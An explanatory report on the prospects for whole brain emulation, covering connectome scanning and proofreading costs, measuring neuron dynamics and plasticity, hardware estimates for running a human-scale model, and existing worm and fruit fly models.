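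One compression method shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without noticeably harming the tracing of neurons. At two bytes per voxel, a one-year scan would produce about 600 terabits of data a second before compression and about 5 afterwards. Google has reported data centres whose internal networks carry up to 13,000 terabits a second. A well-funded project could therefore handle the data if it compressed the images as they arrived.

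The wiring takes up far less space. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so naming the two neurons at a synapse takes 74. Another 26 bits could record the synapse's strength, type and position. At 100 bits each, 170 trillion synapses need 1.7 × 10^16 bits, or about 2 petabytes. Storing 1,000 more bits for every neuron would add only about 11 terabytes.

The raw images are more than 500,000 times as large as the wiring description. Most voxels show the inside of a cell or repeat a boundary that neighbouring voxels also show. But a team can't safely discard the images until it knows which details matter. If the model turned out to lack an important feature, the stored images might be the only place to find it.

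### Tracing and proofreading

Turning images into a wiring diagram starts with aligning the slices precisely, because a small shift between them can make one axon appear to run into another. In the next step, segmentation, a neural network predicts which voxels belong to the same cell. One common type, the flood-filling network, starts at a point inside a neuron and works outwards until it reaches the cell's boundary.

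The software makes two main kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into separate pieces, so some of its synapses seem to belong to no neuron. A merge joins two neurons and assigns one the other's connections. People then inspect and correct the results, a step specialists call proofreading.

Nobody corrects every error in a large sample. *Autoproof* (2025), a paper on automating proofreading, describes checking an entire segmentation as intractable. Proofreaders concentrate on joining enough pieces to identify the neurons, and measure progress by the share of synapses accounted for. This is often good enough for studying a circuit. An emulation might need a more complete map, because no one knows how many wrong or missing connections it could have and still work.

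In the cubic millimetre of human cortex, software identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron, and the first release contained only 104 corrected cells. At that pace, correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people.

Proofreading also made up most of the estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain in a 2023 report by the British research charity Wellcome. According to Asimov Press, Wellcome put imaging at $200–300 million and proofreading at $7–21 billion. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labour at about 100,000 person-years, or around three hours for each of 70 million neurons. The hardest mouse neurons can take 40 hours, so the estimate assumes that most are fairly easy.

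In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) estimates that alignment and segmentation would add about $400 million a year for two years. Payne says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost. That share fits the upper end of Wellcome's range, but at the lower end it is closer to 87%.

Mapping neurons has become much cheaper in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the original roundworm map, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Mammalian neurons cost more to map because they are larger and branch more. Asimov Press puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

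Even at $100 per neuron, a map of the human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press calculates that for a map to cost $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to be about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. Human proofreaders could never work for one cent per neuron, so a human map needs software that leaves almost nothing for people to correct.

### Recent progress on mouse brains

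PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google researchers released in May 2025, produced the largest reported improvement in proofreading. It first proposes many ways of joining fragments. A second model, which sees a larger area, then judges whether each combined shape looks like a real neuron. On high-quality images of mouse cortex, this let a proofreader process up to 84 times as much tissue. An 84-fold speedup would reduce Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years to about 1,200. With the same speedup, a human brain would still need about 1.8 million person-years, assuming each neuron would otherwise take 3.5 hours.

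PRISM, a method from the non-profit E11 Bio, makes neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers use genetic methods to make each cell produce a random combination of protein tags, then stain the expanded tissue to reveal them. Eighteen tags, each present or absent, give 2^18, or 262,144, possible combinations. Software can use these combinations as barcodes to match pieces of the same neuron, even across a damaged slice.

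A mouse brain has far more neurons than that, so many would share a barcode. The barcodes don't all need to be unique, because location can often distinguish two cells that share one. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 tags, about 10 million neurons in a human brain would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

The harder problem is getting the barcodes into the cells. Researchers usually use viruses to carry genes into a living brain, but one of the better viruses that can travel through the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of cells. Someone hoping to be emulated would have to have this treatment before death. PRISM may therefore be much more useful for mapping mouse brains than for copying human ones.

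Payne predicted in December 2024 that a map of an entire mouse brain might be possible within five years, with the mapped volume growing roughly tenfold each year. In 2026, E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* showed a selected group of neurons across 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, or one fifty-thousandth of the brain's volume. At tenfold growth per year, covering the whole brain would take nearly five more years.

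The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is funding a Harvard project that aims to image a larger volume. According to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*, the target is 10 cubic millimetres, or about 2% of a mouse brain, and imaging it may produce more than tens of petabytes of data. The grant runs until August 2028. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* invited further applications, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027, as part of a programme planned to last ten years.

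Wellcome recommended a goal of mapping a mouse brain in 10 to 15 years, while Asimov Press now says about five years and $100 million could be enough. The New York Times (2025) reported that current methods would take decades or centuries. Much of the disagreement is over how many microscopes a project can afford and whether the new methods will keep working on larger samples. For now, the finished whole-brain maps come from much smaller animals, including a male fruit fly whose map has 166,700 neurons (WebWire, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*).

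### Why a wiring map is not enough

A working model must also reproduce how each neuron responds to its inputs, millisecond by millisecond. Scientists have had good equations for this since 1952, when Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the electrical signals in a squid's axon. But some quantities in the equations, such as how quickly a channel opens and how strongly a synapse acts, differ from cell to cell. According to Asimov Press, a model of even a simple neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable values, and detailed models often have millions.

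Researchers can estimate these values by recording living neurons, but no method can record a whole mammalian brain in this way. Light scatters in tissue, so optical methods can distinguish individual cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Electrodes reach deeper but record far fewer neurons. Recordings during human brain surgery have captured about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

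Asimov Press calculates that measuring every human neuron 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion readings a second. The largest optical recordings measure about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, so the human recording would produce nearly a million times as much data. The mouse recordings also rely on genetic changes and surgery that doctors could not ethically perform on a healthy person.

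Watching neurons is not always enough to determine the right values for a model, either. Two model circuits with different synaptic strengths can produce the same activity under ordinary conditions and may behave differently only when something unusual happens. To find out which model is right, a researcher needs to stimulate one neuron and measure the effect on another. Optogenetics does this in animals by giving selected neurons a protein that responds to light, but it cannot yet target individual neurons in a living human brain.

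Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals and applying the results to larger ones. This requires recordings of neural activity and a wiring map from the same animal. Asimov Press describes a project by Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google that recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then scanned its brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. If such data show that a neuron's shape and proteins reliably predict its behaviour, a dead human brain might contain enough information to build a model. If they don't, better scanning alone won't make this possible.

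### Measuring how neurons change

Learning depends on the slower update rules, which involve chemical reactions inside the cell, the genes it switches on and the proteins it makes. Hormones, drugs and sleep can affect all of these.

Scanning cannot directly reveal the rules by which synapses change, because it destroys the tissue. A team can measure a synapse once, but can't measure it again the next day to see whether it has grown. Scanning a second animal doesn't solve this, since that animal started with different wiring. Microscopes can follow a limited number of synapses in living animals, but in less detail than a full scan.

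A more promising approach is to grow many similar neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in the same way, and preserve groups of them at different times. Comparing the groups shows how that kind of neuron usually changes, without following any single cell over time. But neurons in a dish lack a body, normal sensory input and most of the brain's chemical signals, so rules that fit them might not hold in an intact brain.

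The cost depends on how many combinations of neuron type and condition need testing. Growing, stimulating and imaging the cells might cost $30 to $100 per measurement. Testing 1,000 types of neuron under 1,000 conditions each would take a million measurements, which would then cost roughly $100 million including equipment. The number of conditions could be far greater if a neuron's response depends heavily on its neighbours or its earlier activity. A hundred million measurements would cost about $5–10 billion.

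This range gives an idea of the work involved but is little help in judging whether it would succeed. Nobody has established the full update rules for even one type of neuron, so there is no past project to extrapolate from. As with the rest of translation, scientists have to find rules that predict what happens under conditions they have not tested, and better instruments alone are not enough for that.

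Most of this might be a one-time expense. Each person's wiring is different and requires a new scan, but the chemistry of learning is probably similar enough for many emulations to share the same basic rules. Adjusting those rules for genetic differences could still be important, because a small error might have no visible effect in the first minute but gradually change the emulation's memory or personality over several months.

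### Where AI could save time

AI is most useful once the data are on a computer. It can align images, trace neurons, find errors and predict some proteins from their surroundings. It can also help fit models and choose the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. If AI made proofreading free, the cost of Wellcome's mouse project would fall from roughly $8–22 billion to about $1 billion, all of it for imaging and segmentation.

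The laboratory steps are harder to speed up. Preservatives and stains have to soak through tissue, and gels need time to set and swell. A project can process more blocks at once with more equipment and more people or robots, but this does not make the chemistry faster. AI might design a faster microscope, but a factory would still have to build it.

Growing neurons takes even longer. Neurons made from stem cells need about one to three months to develop useful synapses. Growing one batch to find the rules and another to check them would therefore take two to six months, even with unlimited computing and no failed experiments. Asimov Press argues that AI will speed up some stages dramatically, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another.

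Computer simulations of the molecules inside a synapse might eventually replace some of these experiments. With current methods, each simulated measurement costs perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. AI could reduce this cost by finding shortcuts in the calculations, but it can do little to make living cells grow faster. Researchers would still need to check the results against some real cells.

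Researchers would also need to test the whole process on mice before using it on a person. Each test involves preparing and imaging another mouse brain, building the model and comparing its behaviour with the animal's. If the model fails because nobody stained for an important protein, the team may have to start again with a new mouse. A team that made the same mistake with a person could not start again, because the process would have destroyed the person's brain.

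## The computing hardware needed to run an emulation

A team that has scanned and translated a brain still needs a computer that can store the model and run it at a useful speed. Estimates of the computing power required vary widely because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. For most levels of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom put the requirement for a human brain somewhere between 10^15 and 10^30 FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second). Their figures assume that the emulation runs in real time, with one second of brain activity taking one second to compute.

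### How detail multiplies the computing

Each estimate multiplies the number of things the model tracks by the number of operations each needs per step and the number of steps per second. A more detailed model tracks more things and usually takes shorter steps. A network of spiking neurons, level 4 on the 2008 scale, takes 1,000 steps a second. A model of individual molecules, level 10, tracks 10^25 molecules and takes 10^15 steps a second.

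| Level | What the model adds | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 terabytes |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 8 petabytes |
| 5 | Membrane voltages and ion channels | 10^22 | 10 petabytes |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals inside cells | 10^25 | 1 exabyte |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 10 exabytes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 100 exabytes |
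| 9 | Positions of protein complexes | 10^30 | 1 zettabyte |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 310,000 zettabytes |

The requirement grows ten-million-fold from level 4 to level 6, the range most workshop participants favoured. The entries are also very rough. For level 4, the roadmap assumes 10^15 synapses, 10 operations per step and 1,000 steps a second. These multiply to 10^19 operations a second, ten times the figure it prints. Its synapse count is also about six times the 170 trillion used here.

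Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when the hardware for each level would be available by extending past trends in computing. They projected that a billion dollars would buy a level 5 machine by about 2022 on an optimistic trend, or by about 2049 on a cautious one. The optimistic trend has clearly failed, since El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, reaches about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is nearly 6,000 times too slow for level 5 as they defined it.

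Simulating the body and surroundings adds very little computation. The roadmap puts a convincing virtual environment at several hundred trillion FLOP/s and a detailed body at about a hundred trillion, which together are less than a thousandth of the level 4 figure.

### Two reference models

Zanichelli and colleagues replaced the long scale with two worked examples. The simple one uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, which fire at a threshold and slowly lose charge between inputs. Each needs only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so 86 billion of them would need between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, plus whatever the synapses require.

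The detailed example splits each neuron into five connected compartments, so a dendrite can respond partly independently of the cell body. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for ion channels. Each synapse follows a model by Tsodyks and Markram, in which it has a supply of signalling resources that runs down with use and then recovers. The model reproduces changes in a synapse's strength over milliseconds to seconds.

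The computer takes 10,000 steps per second of brain time, one every 0.1 milliseconds. At each step a neuron costs about 345 operations and a synapse about 8. Over a second, that comes to 3.45 × 10^6 operations per neuron and 8 × 10^4 per synapse:

- Neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 ≈ 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- Total: about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98% of the total. Each is far cheaper than a neuron, but there are about 2,000 of them for every neuron.

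Even this model leaves out neuromodulators, glial cells and long-term plasticity, and without long-term plasticity it could not form new memories. The total covers only running the model. Finding its parameter values beforehand could also take a great deal of computing, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate how much.

The detailed model has been compared with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that xAI built for AI, whose theoretical peak is more than 10^20 FLOP/s. This comparison overstates how much of that speed an emulation could use. An H100 reaches its top speed with special circuits for multiplying dense grids of numbers, which suits language models. Those circuits are of little use for brain wiring, which is sparse because each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others.

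*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, makes this point and gives an H100's ordinary speed as 67 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, the detailed model needs about 210,000 H100s, twice as many as Colossus had. The memo contains the most complete public calculation of the hardware for one emulation, but its author notes that the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices. The arithmetic therefore needs checking, and some of it is wrong.

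### Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives

Chips also have to fetch the data they work on. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the computer reads all of them 10,000 times a second, it must move 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so this would take nine million chips. Keeping frequently used data close to the processor would reduce that number, and the memo's final estimate is 400,000 to a million chips.

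Nearly all of this computation is wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire about one to five times a second, so in more than 99.9% of updates, no signal has reached the synapse since the previous step, and its internal quantities have only drifted a little closer to their resting values.

That drift follows a simple formula. If x is one of the synapse's quantities and τ is the time it typically takes to recover, then after a quiet interval Δt:

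x(new) = x(rest) + [x(old) − x(rest)] × e^(−Δt/τ)

The computer can therefore ignore the synapse until a signal arrives, then calculate its current state in one go. This is event-driven updating. It takes about 100 operations per signal, because exponentials are expensive to compute, but it replaces thousands of small steps. With an average of one signal per second:

- Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 1 × 100 = 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s
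- Neurons, still updated at every step: 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- Total: about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s

The synapses now need 800 times less computing, but the whole model needs only about 44 times less. Neurons can't use the same shortcut, because the voltages in their compartments influence one another continuously.

Actual savings would be smaller. When a neuron fires, the computer has to find about 2,000 synapses scattered through its memory, which graphics chips do badly. In one benchmark, this reduced the performance of event-driven models by about a factor of three. Sending signals between thousands of chips might reduce it by another factor of two to five, although nobody has measured this at such a scale. Long-term plasticity roughly doubles the work on synapses. But storing many of the numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 lets a chip process about twice as many. With all these adjustments, the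 memo's estimate is roughly 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

Neurons now account for about 95% of the operations in the basic calculation, so the result depends much more than before on how detailed the neuron model is. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that full biological realism might take hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would need 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 230,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers. Event-driven synapses would hardly reduce that.

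Neuromorphic chips have event-driven updating built into their circuits. The term here refers to the hardware, not to the neuromorphic AI described earlier. One of the largest neuromorphic systems, Intel's Hala Point, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 such systems to hold a human brain's neurons and more than 1,300 to hold its synapses. The chips also work best with simple neuron models, because the more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley equations have to be computed continuously.

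### Fitting the synapses into memory

Skipping calculations for a quiet synapse doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the computer still has to store the synapse's state. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. Simulating long-term plasticity requires storing extra quantities, such as calcium levels and a record of recent activity, which raise the total to about 5 petabytes.

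The memo's author gives a range of 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the number of chips should be:

- 3 × 10^15 ÷ 8 × 10^10 = 37,500
- 5 × 10^15 ÷ 8 × 10^10 = 62,500

Yet the headline estimate is 10,000 to 40,000. The appendix attributes the gap to two steps. Storing some of the numbers in 16 bits reduces the total from 5 petabytes to about 3.5. Pruning, which deletes the weakest synapses, then reduces it to 2 petabytes in the central case and 1 in the optimistic case.

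| Case | Memory | H100s (80 GB) | B300s (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All synapses, 32-bit numbers | 5 petabytes | 62,500 | 17,400 |
| All synapses, some 16-bit numbers | 3.5 petabytes | 43,800 | 12,200 |
| Moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 6,900 |
| Heavy pruning | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 3,500 |

The final column repeats the calculation for Nvidia's B300, a newer chip with 288 gigabytes of memory. All these figures assume that synapse data fills the memory, leaving no room for software or for signals waiting to be delivered.

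Pruning synapses is hard to justify in an emulation. Many synapses are weak, and a brain might work well without most of them, but the author acknowledges that nobody has tested this in a biologically detailed model. The central case discards more than 40% of the synaptic data, and the optimistic case about 70%. Some of those connections could hold part of what the person knew. Until someone shows that they don't, the estimates that keep every synapse are safer.

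16-bit numbers are accurate to about three decimal digits, so if learning strengthens a synapse by a hundredth of a percent, rounding can erase the change. Storing the learning-related quantities in 32 bits instead raises the total memory needed to about 4.5 petabytes, the capacity of about 56,000 H100s.

The appendix also counts the saving from faster 16-bit arithmetic twice, first by halving the number of operations and then by dividing by the chip's 16-bit speed. This gives about 5,000 H100s for the arithmetic, when the correct figure is about 9,000. Memory still requires more H100s than arithmetic does. With B300s the two requirements are close, because the memory fits in 12,000 to 17,000 chips and 10^18 FLOP/s would occupy about 15,000 chips with an H100's ordinary speed. Adding still more memory to each chip would therefore help little unless its ordinary arithmetic also got faster.

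Memory has long improved more slowly than processing. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan has about 540 times as much memory but is about 42,400 times as fast. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips has grown 1.4-fold.

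Even so, a machine big enough for the detailed model probably exists already. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and more than enough nominal speed. Supercomputers of its class typically cost about $600 million. Several AI companies have clusters with more than 60,000 chips. According to one forecast, the world's AI hardware will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, which would have enough memory for roughly 640 to 1,070 emulations if all of it were used for them.

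Emulating a small animal would take even less hardware. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so the same model would fit on 40 to 60 H100s, and a fly's brain would fit on a single chip. A lack of computing power is not what prevents anyone from emulating a mouse.

This changes the odds in Sandberg's model, where hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of the main scenarios. If five compartments per neuron are enough, sufficient hardware already exists and will be more plentiful by the time scanning and neuroscience are ready. A hardware overhang would then be more likely when the first human emulation works. If an emulation needs level 6, hardware is still millions of times too slow and could well arrive last.

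### How fast an emulation could run

Adding chips can't speed up an emulation indefinitely. Each step depends on the one before, and a signal computed on one chip may affect a neuron on another at the next step, so the chips have to exchange signals and stay roughly in sync.

To run at real-time speed with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the computer has 100 microseconds for each step. At five times real time it has 20, and at ten times it has 10. The memo's author assumes 20,000 H100s, so each chip holds 4.3 million neurons:

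4.3 × 10^6 neurons × 345 operations ÷ 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 11 microseconds

At five times real time, about 9 microseconds of each time step remain for synapses and communication. At ten times, computing the neurons alone takes longer than the whole time step. The estimated ceiling is therefore about five times human speed.

That ceiling depends on how many chips share the work. With 40,000 chips, each would process its neurons in under 6 microseconds, and ten times real time might be possible at twice the cost. Using fewer chips with more memory lowers the ceiling. If 12,200 chips with the same arithmetic speed held the whole brain, each would need about 19 microseconds to process its neurons, leaving almost no time for communication at five times real time.

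Communication sets a harder limit. At a hundred times real time, each step would last 1 microsecond. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hop across the network of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, took 1.07 microseconds, so a message would arrive after the step had ended.

Sending messages early can partly get around this. Signals take time to travel along axons, so most messages between chips are not due immediately. In Feng and colleagues' model, the average delay is about 76 steps, and their software sends messages ahead of time when it can, while the processors keep computing. But the shortest delay is a single step, so some chips would still have to wait unless every pair of neurons joined by a very short connection were on the same chip. A better arrangement of neurons might raise the ceiling, but nobody has demonstrated this for a detailed human-scale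 model.

The estimate also assumes that chips process neurons at their full theoretical speed. If they ran at only a tenth of that speed, the 11 microseconds would become about 114, and the emulation would run slightly slower than a living brain. Only running something of that size would show how much speed the chips lose in practice.

### Human-scale runs

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; final version published in 2024) describes a model with 86 billion neurons that ran on 14,012 graphics chips. Each chip had only 16 gigabytes of memory, which limited how many neurons it could hold. The simulation used simple leaky neurons and time steps of 1 millisecond.

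The model took 65 seconds to compute one second of brain activity when neurons fired about 7 times a second, 78.8 seconds when they fired 15 times a second, and 118.8 seconds at 30. The last result is the source of the often-quoted figure of about 1/120 of real time. A straight line through the fastest and slowest results suggests that around 49 seconds of the computing time did not depend on how often the neurons fired.

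At 1/120 of real time, an emulation takes four months to simulate one day of experience, which matters for testing whether it can learn. Wang and Aimone (2024) point out in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that some neurological conditions develop over weeks or months, so researchers studying them need models that run much faster than real time.

The run also had fewer synapses than a human brain. Lu and colleagues report 47.8 trillion, which Wang and Aimone describe as about a tenth of the human total. It is 28% of the 170 trillion used here. The actual number may be lower, because the average number of inputs Lu and colleagues give for each part of the brain implies about 24 trillion connections, half the total they report. They may have counted two types of receptor at each connection.

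Wang and Aimone conclude that today's largest supercomputers are roughly big enough to model every synapse. They are less confident about complexity. Learning, realistic dendrites and random variation at synapses would add to the computation required, and they suggest that neurons could eventually take more computation to model than synapses. The event-driven sum above gives the same result by a different method.

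In September 2026, Feng and colleagues reported a larger run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It used 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, with 11.2 million processor cores, and sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1.1% of the nodes' combined theoretical peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A detailed emulation might use a larger share of the peak, since complex neurons give processors more arithmetic to do between messages, but this result is a good reason to doubt any estimate based on peak speed.

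Much of the loss occurs because brains produce small messages that go to many destinations. A supercomputer's network works best with packets of several thousand bytes. The average message in this run was 357 bytes, and each process had to send messages to about 19,000 others. If sent one at a time, messages that small would use about 4% of a link's capacity. The team's software therefore bundles messages heading in the same direction and passes them from node to node.

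Networks that can handle this traffic are expensive. In the Foresight Institute talk *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?* (2023), Michael Andregg put the price of networking equipment at about $10 per gigabit per second. Each LineShine node has 1,600 gigabits per second of network capacity, so equipping the 18,432 nodes in the run would cost about $295 million at that price.

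Feng and colleagues saved memory with a method that an emulation could not use. Their software generates many synapses when needed instead of storing them all, using a rule and a starting number that always produce the same connections. Knight and Nowotny (2020), in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, used the same idea to fit large models onto a single machine. They note that storing a synapse typically takes at least 32 bits, which would come to about 680 terabytes for a human brain.

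Generating synapses works when any random network with the right statistics will do. No known rule would reproduce a particular person's connections, so an emulation's computer has to store them. These runs simulated a human-sized brain but did not emulate any particular person's, because both teams estimated connections from MRI scans, which are too coarse to show which neurons connect.

Lu and colleagues compared their model with the person they had scanned, who was one of the paper's authors. After they adjusted the model to fit his brain scans at rest, its blood-oxygen signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with his. The average fell to 0.53 for scans taken while he rated pictures. Because these signals measure neural activity indirectly and the team had tuned the model to match them, even a close fit is weak evidence about individual neurons.

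Simulating neurons in biological detail can require a lot of hardware. Feng and colleagues describe a recent run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku that modeled the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million biologically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. It used 145,728 nodes, or one for every 62 neurons, whereas LineShine's simpler model had about 4.7 million neurons per node. The machines and software differ, so this is not a clean comparison of hardware needs, but it shows why a count of 86 billion neurons is, by itself, a poor measure of how close a run is to emulation.

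### Matching what the brain can do

People discussing the brain and computing often cite a much lower estimate from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to match the human brain's performance at tasks. He considered 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, with a central estimate of 10^15, which is 300 to 1,000 times less than the event-driven estimate for an emulation.

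The two numbers measure different things. Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough for some program to do what the brain does by any method, whereas an emulation has to use the brain's own method. A pocket calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers in a fraction of a second with very little computing. To get the same answer from an emulated accountant, the computer would have to update billions of neurons for several minutes, including those that control balance and breathing.

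A single H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s on dense matrix calculations, which by Carlsmith's central estimate might be enough raw speed to match a human brain. But Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes to match* makes clear that having the hardware is different from having the right software. An emulation would get its software from the scan, whereas synthetic AI gets it from training, which takes computing and data that the 10^15 figure does not include.

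The gap gives synthetic AI an advantage that faster chips won't remove. Its designers can discard anything that doesn't help with the task and choose methods that suit the hardware, while an emulation's builders have to keep whatever the brain uses, even mechanisms that evolved because of the limits of living cells.

### Distilling an emulation

Builders might narrow the difference by distilling the emulation, which means training a smaller network to reproduce its responses. AI companies already use distillation to make cheaper versions of their models. In principle, it could produce a network that behaves like the person without simulating 170 trillion synapses.

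How hard it is to train the smaller network depends on what data it can learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could train a separate network to reproduce each region's signals. Data would be plentiful, since 86 billion neurons firing once a second produce 86 billion spikes a second. If the regions are too entangled for this, the network may have to learn from behaviour alone. A person speaks only a few words a second, so collecting enough examples would take far longer.

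According to the memo, distilling the next few seconds of a person's behaviour into a neural network might take fairly little compute. The network could answer questions in the person's style and use much of their knowledge. It would have better training data than a language model trained on a diary, because its trainers could ask the emulation about things the person never wrote down.

But they couldn't ask about everything. If a memory never came up in training, the network might invent something plausible, just as the diary model would. It might also respond wrongly to an unusual situation, such as a serious temptation or threat, because it had seen few examples. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to catch this because they would mostly cover the same kinds of situation as the training.

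Long-term change is harder to copy. A person's beliefs and character shift over months as their synapses change. If a network is trained only on short responses, nothing in that training would make it change in the same way. Teaching it to do so might require running the emulation through months or years of experience. At five times real time, one year would take about ten weeks on tens of thousands of chips, and it would show only one of the ways a life might go. If emulations are conscious, producing this training data would also mean putting someone through those years.

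By the definitions used here, a network distilled from behaviour is a simulation, however convincing it is. Distilling each brain region separately would preserve more of the original, because the regions would still exchange signals as they did in the brain, but the processing inside each region would differ. A network distilled from a tax lawyer might still draft good contracts, but researchers would have to test separately whether it would learn a new tax code the way she would, or refuse the same clients.

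## What has been emulated so far, and when a human brain might be

Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal, not even a worm whose wiring diagram was published in 1986. Small animals are still the best test of whether copying a brain's structure is enough to reproduce what it does, because researchers can map nearly every neuron and compare the model with living animals.

### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. Consumer hardware can run a model of all of them, so computing power is not the obstacle to emulating the worm.

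The 1986 map, a composite of five animals, recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten maps of individual worms since then. These maps show that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. All these worms crawl and feed, so either many individual connections are dispensable or something else compensates when they are missing.

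Signals also travel by routes that a wiring map doesn't show. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons release molecules that reach cells they have no synapse with. Many of these molecules are neuropeptides, and the worm has more than 300 of these. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them.

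OpenWorm, an open-source project that began around 2011, set out to model a worm from its ion channels up to its behaviour. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project used values from other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but its neurons drive the body without receiving any sensory feedback from it.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, connects a simulated worm's nervous system, body and surroundings in a closed loop. It models 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The neurons drive a soft body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid, and the worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. When the team deleted the synapses or gap junctions from the model, the neural activity broke down and the worm could no longer move forward properly.

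The team checked only five neurons directly against electrical recordings and estimated the rest from cells with similar functions. An optimisation program then adjusted the synapses until the neurons tended to be active in the same combinations as in recordings of real worms. The close match to those recordings is therefore weak evidence that the synapses are right. BAAIWorm also leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons, all its neuropeptides and nearly all its behaviour, including its ability to learn that a smell means food.

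Critics often cite the worm as proof that emulation doesn't work. Asimov Press replies that the worm is unusually hard to measure. While it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and the best recordings capture less than a third of its neurons. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron turns inputs into outputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. The worm is good evidence that a wiring map alone is not enough. But nobody has made these measurements yet, so we don't know from the worm whether adding them to the map would be enough.

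### The fruit fly

In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Proofreading the connectome's first version took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026).

Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build about the simplest working model possible. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same threshold, the same time constant and the same delay. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is:

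w(i, j) = W × s(j) × n(i, j)

Here n is the number of synapses the map shows between the two neurons, and s is +1 if neuron j excites other cells or −1 if it inhibits them. Software predicted each neuron's sign from the electron microscope images. The team set W, a single constant for the whole brain, by trial and error. Parts of this brain therefore differ only in their wiring and those signs.

When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity reached the motor neurons that extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model also predicted which neurons in between respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. The team compared these predictions with experiments on living flies, including some that used light to activate a chosen neuron and see whether the fly tried to feed. A similar exercise traced the circuit that makes a fly groom its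 antennae.

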